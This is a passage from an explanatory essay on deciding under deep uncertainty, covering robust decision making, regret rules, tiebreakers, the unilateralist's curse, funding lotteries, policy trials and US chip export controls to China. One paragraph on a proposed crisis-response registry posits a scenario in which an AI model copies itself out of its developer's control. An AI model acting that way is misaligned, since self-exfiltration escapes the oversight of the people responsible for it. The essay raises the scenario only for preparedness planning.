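Mogensen and Thorstad's reply to the worry applies when analysts count probability estimates rather than futures. They might ask for what share of the range from 35% to 65% a policy's average is good enough. If one figure in the range were correct, that share would amount to a probability that the policy is good enough. But on Joyce's view, evenly ambiguous evidence doesn't support any single figure, so there is no correct one to discover. The share then measures how much of the range the policy is acceptable over,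 and isn't a probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this reply is. RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct figure. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, as they more commonly do, because exactly one future will happen. Analysts who count futures should therefore admit that they are weighting them, and check whether the ranking stays the same under other reasonable weights.

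### Why settle for good enough?

In one sense, a policy is robust if it is the best choice under many different assumptions. RDM's developers usually recommend robust satisficing instead, choosing the policy that is good enough under the widest range of assumptions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what justifies preferring "good enough" to "best".

They answer with an analogy to voting, in which each admissible probability is a voter. Choosing the policy that is best under the most probabilities is like plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, where each voter can approve several candidates and the one with the most approvals wins.

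Plurality voting can split a majority. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined climate policy to a carbon tax. If someone divides the combined policy into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each might get 30%, and the tax would win with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who approve of one combined policy would also approve of the other, so the tax would still lose. This is an advantage for policy analysis because officials can divide almost any policy into many versions.

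The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which options are available. RDM usually defines it as having small regret, so adding an option can turn a winner into a loser, just as it does under minimax regret. Its developers prefer regret because decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, particularly for catastrophes. An uninhabitable Earth would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret.

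Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can change which policy wins. For the chip policies, suppose "good enough" means an average of at least 57. The quota meets that standard throughout the range from 35% to 65%, while strict limits fail below about 44% and licensed sales fail above about 61%. If the standard is 62, the quota passes only above about 57%, strict limits pass above about 52% and licensed sales never pass, so strict limits win. A standard is easiest to defend if it marks something that matters in itself, such as the point at which a country can no longer protect its essential services.

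The voting analogy doesn't show that robust satisficing is the best rule either. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods, which don't need a threshold, might be better than both plurality and approval voting.

### A test on climate policy

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) shows how much difference these rules can make in a real policy debate. The researchers started from published models of the climate and the economy, each with four main parts: population and economic growth, the response of the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. Experts disagree about all four, so the researchers combined different versions of the parts into 100 model structures.

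For each of the 100 structures, they calculated the emissions policy that would be best if that structure were correct. They then tested every policy under every structure and measured how far it fell short of the best policy for that structure. Within each structure, they averaged over the uncertainties that do have accepted probabilities.

Under the minimax regret policy, which has the smallest maximum regret, net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. When Rennels and colleagues gave every structure the same probability and maximised average welfare, emissions reached zero almost thirty years later than under the minimax regret policy.

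Minimax regret leads to fast emissions cuts because the worst mistakes come from cutting too slowly. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much produced roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases combined slow cuts with models in which warming permanently reduces economic growth. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming was between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the structure, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all 10,000 combinations.

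Ranking the study's 100 policies by average regret gave almost the same path until 2050 as ranking them by maximum regret. The paths differed later because, under the average-regret policy, carbon dioxide removal took several more decades to exceed emissions. Rennels and colleagues conclude that their near-term result doesn't depend much on how they summarise regret.

Anderson and Zachary show that minimising average regret with equal weights is mathematically the same as maximising average welfare with equal weights, provided that both use the same units and the same options. Yet the average-regret policy reaches zero emissions in 2050, and the equal-weight policy nearly thirty years later. The options differed, because the equal-weight policy was not one of the 100 candidates. Some of the gap may therefore come from the limited choice of candidates or the way the study measures regret,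 rather than from concern about the worst cases.

The range of models also matters, and Rennels and colleagues had far fewer models of the cost of cutting emissions than of the damage from warming. If they had included more scenarios in which fast cuts prove extremely expensive, the largest regrets might have been less one-sided. Their policies also couldn't change course as evidence arrived. The study makes a good case that slow cuts are the more dangerous mistake in the models it used, but it doesn't establish 2050 as the right date.

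### How little there is on AI

Researchers have proposed this kind of analysis for AI policy much more often than they have carried it out. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on a model or probabilities. It recommends that policymakers have the means to act early, adjust rules quickly as conditions change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. But it doesn't compare specific policies across scenarios.

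*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closer to RDM. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and pay too little attention to how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. RDM could expose such weaknesses by testing policies against hundreds of plausible futures. The paper proposes a public registry of planned responses but doesn't run that test.

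Under this proposal, a public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, such as one in which an AI model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. This could reveal where a policy fails, which is a central part of RDM, but it wouldn't rank policies.

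A ranking like the climate study's would be harder to produce for AI. Rennels and colleagues assembled their 100 structures from published models that researchers had debated for years. Analysts of chip policy would have to model much from scratch, including how chips affect AI progress and how a rival would respond. If they ranked policies by maximum regret, one or two of their most extreme assumptions could determine the result, as happened in the British electricity case.

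## Secondary reasons, lotteries and splitting

Ministers who have compared two policies by expected value, robustness and regret may still find them close. Many would then look for a tiebreaker, a secondary reason to use only when the main comparison does not settle the choice. They might favour the cheaper policy, the one they promised to voters or the one their allies want.

### What can break a near-tie

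Some of these reasons are effects that the main estimate left out, such as cost and speed. Who is best placed to act can matter even more. Suppose a foundation expects a measles programme and a polio programme to save 1,000 lives each. Another donor is 80% likely to pay for the measles programme if the foundation doesn't, but nobody else would pay for the polio programme. The foundation's money would then save an average of 1,000 lives if spent on polio but only 200 if spent on measles, ignoring what the other donor would do with its unspent money.

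Honesty, promises and fairness are a different kind of reason, because they can count against a policy whose effects are good. But ministers should weigh a serious promise before they judge whether the policies are tied. If they would break a promise to chip buyers for a policy that was 10 points better, but not for one that was 2 points better, the promise is worth between 2 and 10 points to them. They should give it that weight in every comparison.

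A near-tie is also a good opportunity to cooperate with people who disagree, because giving way loses little. Suppose the trade ministry thinks licensed sales are 2 points better than strict limits, while the defence ministry thinks they are 20 points worse. They also disagree about a shipping rule, where the trade ministry thinks its preferred option is 20 points better and the defence ministry thinks its own is 2 points better. If the trade ministry gives way on sales and the defence ministry gives way on shipping, each loses 2 points and gains 20 by its own estimates. The bargain depends on both ministries keeping their word.

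The obvious objection to tiebreakers is that anything relevant should already be in the estimate. Cost, for example, should either be subtracted there or play no part in the decision. The objection is right about the foundation, whose first estimate missed a large gap of 800 lives. It also exposes the common mistake of counting a cost twice. If strict limits lead by 60 to 58 after the analysts have subtracted every cost, ministers make this mistake by calling the result a tie and choosing the cheaper policy.

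One reply is that estimating every effect takes work, and most of that work is wasted when one option is 20 points ahead. Analysts can reasonably start with the main effects and add the others only if the result is close. They still have to consider the size of the secondary effects, since a saving of one dollar shouldn't outweigh a 2-point lead.

Another reply is that people may disagree about how to convert a secondary reason into points. The philosopher Douglas MacKay meets a version of this problem in *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, a paper on the ethics of policy experiments. He accepts that cost bears on which policy a government should adopt, but treats which policy works better as a separate question. Reporting the two answers separately lets ministers see what they would give up to save money.

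Neither reply justifies a tiebreaker that someone thinks of after seeing the scores. An official with ten secondary reasons to choose from can probably find one that favours any policy. Ministers can prevent this by listing their tiebreakers, in order, before the estimates arrive. Even then, a small bonus may not settle a choice between incomparable options.

### How a threshold can produce a cycle

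Ministers who use a tiebreaker need to decide when two options are close enough to count as tied. The simplest way is to set a threshold, but this can produce a circular ranking. Suppose they compare three plans for inspecting imported food, treat any gap under 3 points as a tie, and break ties by choosing the cheaper plan.

| Plan | Score | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 1 |
| Standard | 62 | 2 |
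| Full | 64 | 3 |

The basic plan beats the standard plan because they are only 2 points apart and the basic plan is cheaper. The standard plan beats the full plan for the same reason. But the full plan beats the basic plan, because its 4-point lead is too large to count as a tie.

This means the order of discussion decides the outcome. If officials compare two of the plans and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore get any of the three adopted.

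The usual fix is to apply the tiebreaker once, to every option within 3 points of the best score. The full plan scores highest, and the standard plan is within 3 points of it, but the basic plan is not. The standard plan is cheaper than the full plan, so the ministers adopt it whatever order they discuss the plans in.

This removes the cycle but leaves other problems. The 3-point threshold is arbitrary, and with a 5-point threshold the basic plan would win. Small changes in a score near the cutoff can also have large effects. If a new study raised the basic plan's score from 60 to 61.1, it would come within 3 points of the best and win on cost. Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the result. If someone proposed a deluxe plan that scores 66 and costs $4 million, the standard plan would be 4 points behind the best and no longer qualify. The full plan would then win because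 it is cheaper than the deluxe plan.

Ministers could avoid all of this by deciding how many points $1 million is worth and subtracting the cost from each score. At 1 point, the basic, standard and full plans score 59, 60 and 61, so the full plan wins. At 3 points, they score 57, 56 and 55, so the basic plan wins. At 2 points, all three tie at 58. The standard plan, which won under the repaired rule, does not win outright at any fixed price. The repaired rule is therefore best kept for cases where ministers can't agree on even a rough price.

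### When several people could each act alone

Other people's disagreement deserves much more weight when any one of them could take the same step alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but the most optimistic member decides for everyone by mentioning it at a conference.

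In their model, every actor wants what is best for everyone and judges the act's value independently, with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Each acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is V and there are N actors, the chance that at least one acts is:

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Here F(−V) is the chance that a single actor's error is too small to make the act look worthwhile. If the true value is zero, that chance is one half. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one favours the act is about 97%.

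An act with a true value of exactly zero does no harm, but in any near-tie between acting and holding back, there is a real possibility that the act is slightly bad. The table gives the true value in standard errors of one actor's estimate and assumes bell-shaped errors.

| True value of the act | One actor decides | Five actors, any can act | Five actors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 3% |
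| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| +1 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

The opposite problem arises when any one actor can block something. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five can block it alone, and good resolutions fail too often.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They can start by sharing evidence. If they still disagree, they can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote and accept the result. If they can't communicate, each can act only if they judge that a majority would approve. These norms, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought", don't require anyone to change their opinion.

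Someone who can't consult the others can also demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do. A person with one possible rival should then act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard errors, and a person with three only if it is above one standard error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the same model, argues that the curse doesn't apply to agents as such. Actors who know about the curse can correct for much of it.

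Deferring to the group has limits. For instance, it is unclear who should vote. Counting only those able to act leaves out people who could have built the technology but thought it a bad idea, as well as everyone else it would affect. One country might insist on voting and then ignore the result. The model also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed study, they would make the same mistake, and a vote wouldn't correct it.

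The main reason for doubt is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle.

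They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures. One such failure was Thomas Austin's decision to have European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 for hunting, which started a lasting plague. They add that societies used to punish dissent heavily, so the curse may have offset too much conformity. That is plausible, but it means the principle's value depends on how strongly a group already discourages people from acting alone. The principle is most useful where nobody faces such pressure and the act can't be undone.

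### Picking and drawing lots

Ministers may run out of secondary reasons too. In a 1977 essay, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is deciding on the basis of reasons, from picking, which people do when they are indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans, who has a good reason to take a can but no reason to take one over another.

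Ullmann-Margalit adds in *Opting* that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons, not the stakes. A government may therefore pick a chip policy without being careless if its estimates are exactly tied after two studies and a third isn't worth the cost. But Patricia, who couldn't rank an artist's life against a banker's, isn't in the shopper's position, because she has strong and different reasons for each career that don't simply balance.

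In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from holding a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The difference matters in public office because a minister who claims to have simply picked a contractor can't show that friendship or prejudice played no part, whereas anyone can check a public draw. A lottery also gives people the same chance when they have equally good claims to something they can't share. This fairness argument is weaker for policies, since a policy has no claim to be adopted.

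A lottery usually has a lower expected value than the best option. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder with a complete probability model can always do at least as well by making a fixed choice. A lottery's expected value is a weighted average of its options' expected values, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and it equals the highest only when the options are exactly tied.

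The argument changes if the funder has only a range for each proposal's quality. Suppose there is money for one of two proposals, and their ranges overlap, so either could be better. If the funder just picks one, in the worst case it has no chance of funding the better proposal. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance whichever is better. Goldberg and colleagues therefore recommend that funders who care about the worst case choose at random. They add that a proposal should never win while one whose entire range is higher loses.

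This guarantee holds only before the toss. Afterwards the funder has one proposal, which may be the worse one. The argument is more persuasive for an agency that awards hundreds of grants, where luck tends to even out, than for a government making a single large decision.

### Research funders that draw lots

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main research funder, has drawn lots among near-equal proposals since 2019. In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021), Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the SNSF, explains why. Panels sometimes had to choose between proposals near the funding cutoff that they found virtually impossible to tell apart. That pressure could lead them to use irrelevant criteria or give some criteria too much weight.

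The foundation first tried the lottery on fellowships for young researchers. Two reviewers score each proposal, and the foundation funds the clearly excellent ones and rejects the clearly weak ones. A panel discusses and ranks the rest. A separate committee then sets the cutoff and decides whether to enter any proposals near it in a draw. Staff put numbered slips into capsules, draw them from a transparent bowl and film the process. Each applicant in the draw learns that chance decided the result.

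Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a statistical method for deciding which proposals enter the lottery. It estimates each proposal's likely rank, allowing for some panel members scoring more strictly than others, and gives each estimate a range with a 50% chance of containing the true rank. A proposal enters the lottery if its range overlaps the cutoff. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure a political choice, made to keep the lotteries small. A 95% range would be wider and bring in more proposals.

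They tried the method on a real call from February 2020, in which five panels discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. Three panels needed no lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided only 4 of the 32 fellowships.

According to Bieri, applicants mostly asked technical questions and none objected to the lottery as such. Some panel members worried that it would damage the foundation's reputation, but their trust grew with experience. The lottery is still in use, and fundsforNGOs (2026) reports that the SNSF's new limits on how often researchers may apply include exceptions for proposals affected by random selection.

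Sharp cutoffs cause the same problem here as in the food inspection example. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. The top proposal wins outright, and the next two each have an even chance of the other award. If one reviewer gives the fourth-ranked proposal an extra point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one in three. In tests on real conference reviews, changing one score by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, under both the Swiss method and the one Goldberg and colleagues had proposed a year earlier.

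A new lottery design makes the chance of winning rise steadily with the score, from 0% at a lower limit to 100% at an upper limit, so a small change in a score has only a small effect. In one example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. Nobody has yet tested whether this design reduces the time panels spend arguing about borderline cases.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, leaves much more to chance. Since 2022 its assessors have only checked whether applications for small grants are good enough, and a lottery decides among the roughly 60% that pass. An outstanding application can therefore lose to one that barely passed. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round.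 Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

Most of that change in awards could be due to the change in who applied, though a lottery that attracts new applicants is still useful. The comparison is before and after, with no control group. The academy also wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, but extra applications add to it. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research itself.

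Whether lotteries lead to worse research depends on how informative reviewers' scores are about borderline work. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) compared ways of accepting a few more papers from 10,625 that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected, and measured success by later citations. When citations were counted over two years, accepting the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery at every budget tested.

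Wang also tested the idea behind the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel. When extra places equal to 10% of the year's accepted papers were available, favouring papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery. On average, the papers chosen this way ranked 7.75 percentile points lower for citations than those with the best average scores (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09).

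This is good evidence against drawing lots among everyone a panel rejects. It is weaker evidence against the Swiss method, because Wang's lottery included the worst rejected papers as well as the borderline ones. Wang cites a study of a US health funder that temporarily lowered its cutoff and supported 165 extra projects. The extra projects' citations per dollar were not clearly different from those of 458 projects above the cutoff. Citations measure quality imperfectly, but together these results suggest that a lottery sacrifices little quality if limited to proposals with nearly equal scores.

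More funders may soon face this question. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of proposals to a large European fellowship programme now score below its 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%, a change that coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. If AI makes weak proposals read like strong ones, more scores will bunch together even though the research ideas differ as much as before. Choosing by lottery would then ignore real differences that a better test, such as an interview, might reveal.

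### Randomising between policies

A government can also use chance to learn which policy is better. It might introduce one policy in a random half of its districts and another in the rest, then compare the results. "Policy equipoise" is the principle that this is permissible when relevant experts are meaningfully uncertain about which policy is better.

MacKay says equipoise can hold even if 70% of the experts favour one policy, or if all of them are 60% confident that it is better. A stricter standard would rule out most trials and stop many others halfway, as soon as early results favoured one side. By MacKay's standard, a trial would clearly be acceptable when one policy has a 58% chance of being better.

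MacKay argues that running a trial first can have a higher expected value than permanently adopting the likelier winner everywhere, because permanent adoption carries a reasonable chance of being stuck with the inferior policy. This is compatible with Claxton's argument, which might seem to require immediate adoption. Suppose cash grants are expected to beat food parcels by 2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 10. A one-year trial that gives food parcels to half the districts loses 1 point on average. If the trial measures the difference with a standard error of 10 points, the earlier formula puts its value at 1.9 points in each later year, or about 17 points over the next nine years.

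Judging whether one policy is superior to another is harder when there are several goals. MacKay proposes that a policy is superior if experts can reasonably expect it to achieve a more valuable set of outcomes overall. He rejects requiring it to be better on every important outcome, because researchers could then justify almost any trial by adding one more outcome they were unsure about.

On that view, uncertainty could not have justified a Zambian trial that began in 2010, in which some poor families received about $12 a month and others had to wait. Researchers already knew that such grants improved food supplies and school enrolment, though they were unsure about the effects on children's health. They instead defended the trial on the grounds that the government couldn't afford to pay every eligible family at once.

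MacKay's view requires researchers to judge how much different outcomes matter, and he suggests they draw on moral theory, surveys and public deliberation. He leaves open how much evidence is enough to end reasonable uncertainty. A trial also needs many separate places or people, which limits where it can be used in practice. A government can try two welfare policies in different districts, but it can't easily apply two export policies to the same rival and see which works better.

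### Splitting resources

When money or people can be divided, a government can split them between options. The economist Charles Manski used minimax regret to work out how to split them between an option with a known result and an uncertain one. His usual examples are doctors or officials who assign treatments to a large population.

Suppose the known option is worth a if it receives everything, and the uncertain option is worth between L and U if it does, where L < a < U. Let s be the share that goes to the uncertain option, and assume each option's value is proportional to its share.

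1. If the uncertain option turns out to be worth U, it should have received everything. The split produces sU + (1 − s)a, so the regret is (1 − s)(U − a).
2. If it turns out to be worth L, it should have received nothing. The split produces sL + (1 − s)a, so the regret is s(a − L).
3. Raising s reduces the regret in step 1 and increases the regret in step 2. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which gives:

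s = (U − a) / (U − L)

Values between L and U never produce a larger regret than these two extremes. With a = 60, L = 50 and U = 70, the share is 10/20, or half.

| Share to the uncertain option | Regret if it is worth 50 | Regret if it is worth 70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

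Splitting equally cuts the largest regret from 10 to 5, and in a near-tie it gives up very little expected value. If the uncertain option has an expected value of 61, the split is worth 60.5, only half a point less than putting everything into that option. If its expected value were 68, the split would give up 4 points, which is a lot to lose for protection against regret.

The split depends on U and L, the limits set for the uncertain option's value. If its supporters persuade the government that it could be worth as much as 90, rather than 70, its share rises from half to three quarters, even if that outcome is extremely unlikely. Ministers should ask for evidence for both limits before they divide the budget.

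Splitting can also add overhead. If running two programmes uses up more than 5 points' worth of the budget, the equal split no longer has a smaller maximum regret than backing one option. Some projects, like a half-built bridge, produce nothing until they reach a certain size. Suppose the uncertain option needs at least 70% of the budget to produce anything. An equal split would then produce only 30 points, all from the known option, and the maximum regret would be 40. Giving the uncertain option exactly 70% would keep the maximum regret down to 7. If it needed the whole budget, no split would help.

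Some acts can't be divided. A country can't ratify half a treaty, and a scientist who reveals half of a dangerous method may give a competent reader enough to work out the rest. Tossing a coin between acting and holding back would give the same average regret as an equal split, 5 points in either extreme case, but the country's actual regret would be either 0 or 10.

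## Chip exports and limits on compute

A country can compromise on export policy in a way it can't on ratifying a treaty, by selling a rival its older chips and withholding the newest. The United States has had roughly this policy towards China since December 2025, when President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of the H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still can't buy legally.

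### What the rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence. Exporting the most powerful chips to China requires a licence, and so does reselling them there later. The current controls date from October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS has since widened them, with some reversals, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced AI. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment.

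According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the H200 licences limit sales to China to 50% of sales to US customers, require sellers to check their customers to keep the chips from military users, and give the US government 25% of the price.

Very few chips were exported at first. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

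BIS approved the sale of far more chips than were delivered. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records for Nvidia and its competitor AMD, summarised in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

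Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop them using remote access to get around limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is based in the US.

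Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, but as of 4 December the final text was not yet public and none of the three bills was law.

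By then Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. The practical difference between licensed sales and a ban was therefore much smaller than 879,000 chips, at least for the moment.

### Why analysts disagree

The main argument for strict limits is that if advanced AI requires enormous computing power, Chinese developers with fewer chips will take longer to build it. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue that an America with no close rival could slow its own most advanced work until safety catches up. Jake Sullivan, who called the H200 decision "nuts", was US national security adviser when the 2022 controls began.

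However, a lead helps safety only if someone uses it for safety work. Sullivan and Feldman themselves observe that many leading American laboratories are putting their resources into huge training runs instead of safe deployment. A six-month delay in China could lead to six months of extra safety research in the United States or to no extra research.

Smuggling reduces the delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing its chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He did not say how many. Smuggling is also a problem for licensed sales, because a seller that can't trace its chips can't keep them from military users.

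Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that chips matter less than they used to. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a competitive model cheaply by managing memory better and using synthetic data. This shows that limits on chips don't stop progress, but not that chips no longer matter, since a laboratory with ten times as many could use the same methods on a larger scale. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

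Strict limits could also speed up China's own chip industry by removing its strongest competitor. Brookings points to GLM-5, an AI model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on domestic chips. This argument for selling H200s became weaker in 2026, when Washington offered the chips and Beijing restricted imports anyway. James reports that domestic chips came to dominate the Chinese market. The earlier controls may have prompted Beijing's push for self-reliance, but loosening them now doesn't seem to reverse it.

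Strict limits could also reduce US influence if other countries build on Chinese technology. Repeated policy changes have a similar effect. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, the Trump administration dropped it that May, and Congress then pushed to tighten controls that the president was relaxing. Chatham House calls the result the "worst of both worlds", because suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around it.

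The effect on a possible US-Chinese agreement about AI is the hardest to judge. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). New limits could make talks harder or give Washington something to trade. There is little evidence either way.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman argue that many of these disputes are really about what kind of future people expect. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or be "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and limited for a long period. They also ask whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or planning to imitate them and spread cheap versions. Two answers to each of these three questions produce eight possible worlds.

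| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Possible national mobilisation; chip controls as tight as enforcement allows; talks on mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, share access with allies, slow down if safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep pace while strengthening defences; chip controls at best buy time |
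| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, or hold back |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Long-term research and fast adoption; chip controls still useful |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad; chip controls do little and could backfire |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default |

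A government should pick the world it thinks most likely and consider how each policy would perform there. It should then protect itself against the worst worlds, particularly World 1, even if they are less likely. For each policy, officials should ask whether it works in several worlds, whether they could reverse it, and how much damage it would do if their main forecast were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change on the three questions and update the odds of each world.

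This is close to Robust Decision Making, without the computer model. It is good at finding hidden assumptions, but counting the worlds in which a policy works would again treat them all as equally likely. Some worlds are also unstable. World 2 would end if China started racing, which Sullivan and Feldman expect to happen "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

Export policy also affects how likely each scenario is, since tighter controls can make catching up harder, as the essay acknowledges. Comparing policies separately in each scenario can then give the wrong answer. Suppose licensed sales are worth 82 if catching up is hard and 52 if it is easy, while strict limits are worth 80 and 50. Licensed sales are 2 points better in both cases. But if catching up has a 60% chance of being hard under strict limits and only a 40% chance under licensed sales, strict limits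 are worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68, and licensed sales are worth 0.4 × 82 + 0.6 × 52 = 64. The rule against choosing a dominated option is therefore safe only when the choice doesn't change how likely each scenario is.

### An argument that depended on a plateau

Brookings used the same framework in February 2026 to defend looser controls. It argued that AI scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power, seemed "to have hit a wall", that leading models were becoming interchangeable, and that future gains would come from useful applications. In that case, strict limits would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. Brookings said a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was close and required chips that only the United States had.

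AI progress did not plateau in 2026. By June, METR's hardest software tasks could no longer set an upper limit on what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do. In October, as The New York Times reported, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computational problems are. Anyone who supported H200 sales because they expected a plateau should now be much less confident in that position.

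That doesn't settle the case for strict limits, because progress could still level off before superintelligence, and some of the year's gains may have come from better training methods rather than more chips. Brookings also had evidence suggesting that catching up is easy, namely capable Chinese models running on Chinese chips. If catching up is easy, the world may be moving from World 7 towards World 3, where chip controls are worth less than in World 1. Sullivan and Feldman think the controls would be useless in World 3 if China had a good enough alternative to American chips.

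The argument's premise was at least explicit, in both its title and text, so readers could tell when the premise had failed. Many policy arguments leave their premises unstated. When a choice depends on one uncertain fact, officials should write down that fact, the probability at which they would change their minds (about 49% in the invented payoff table) and when they will check again.

### Whether the choice is really close

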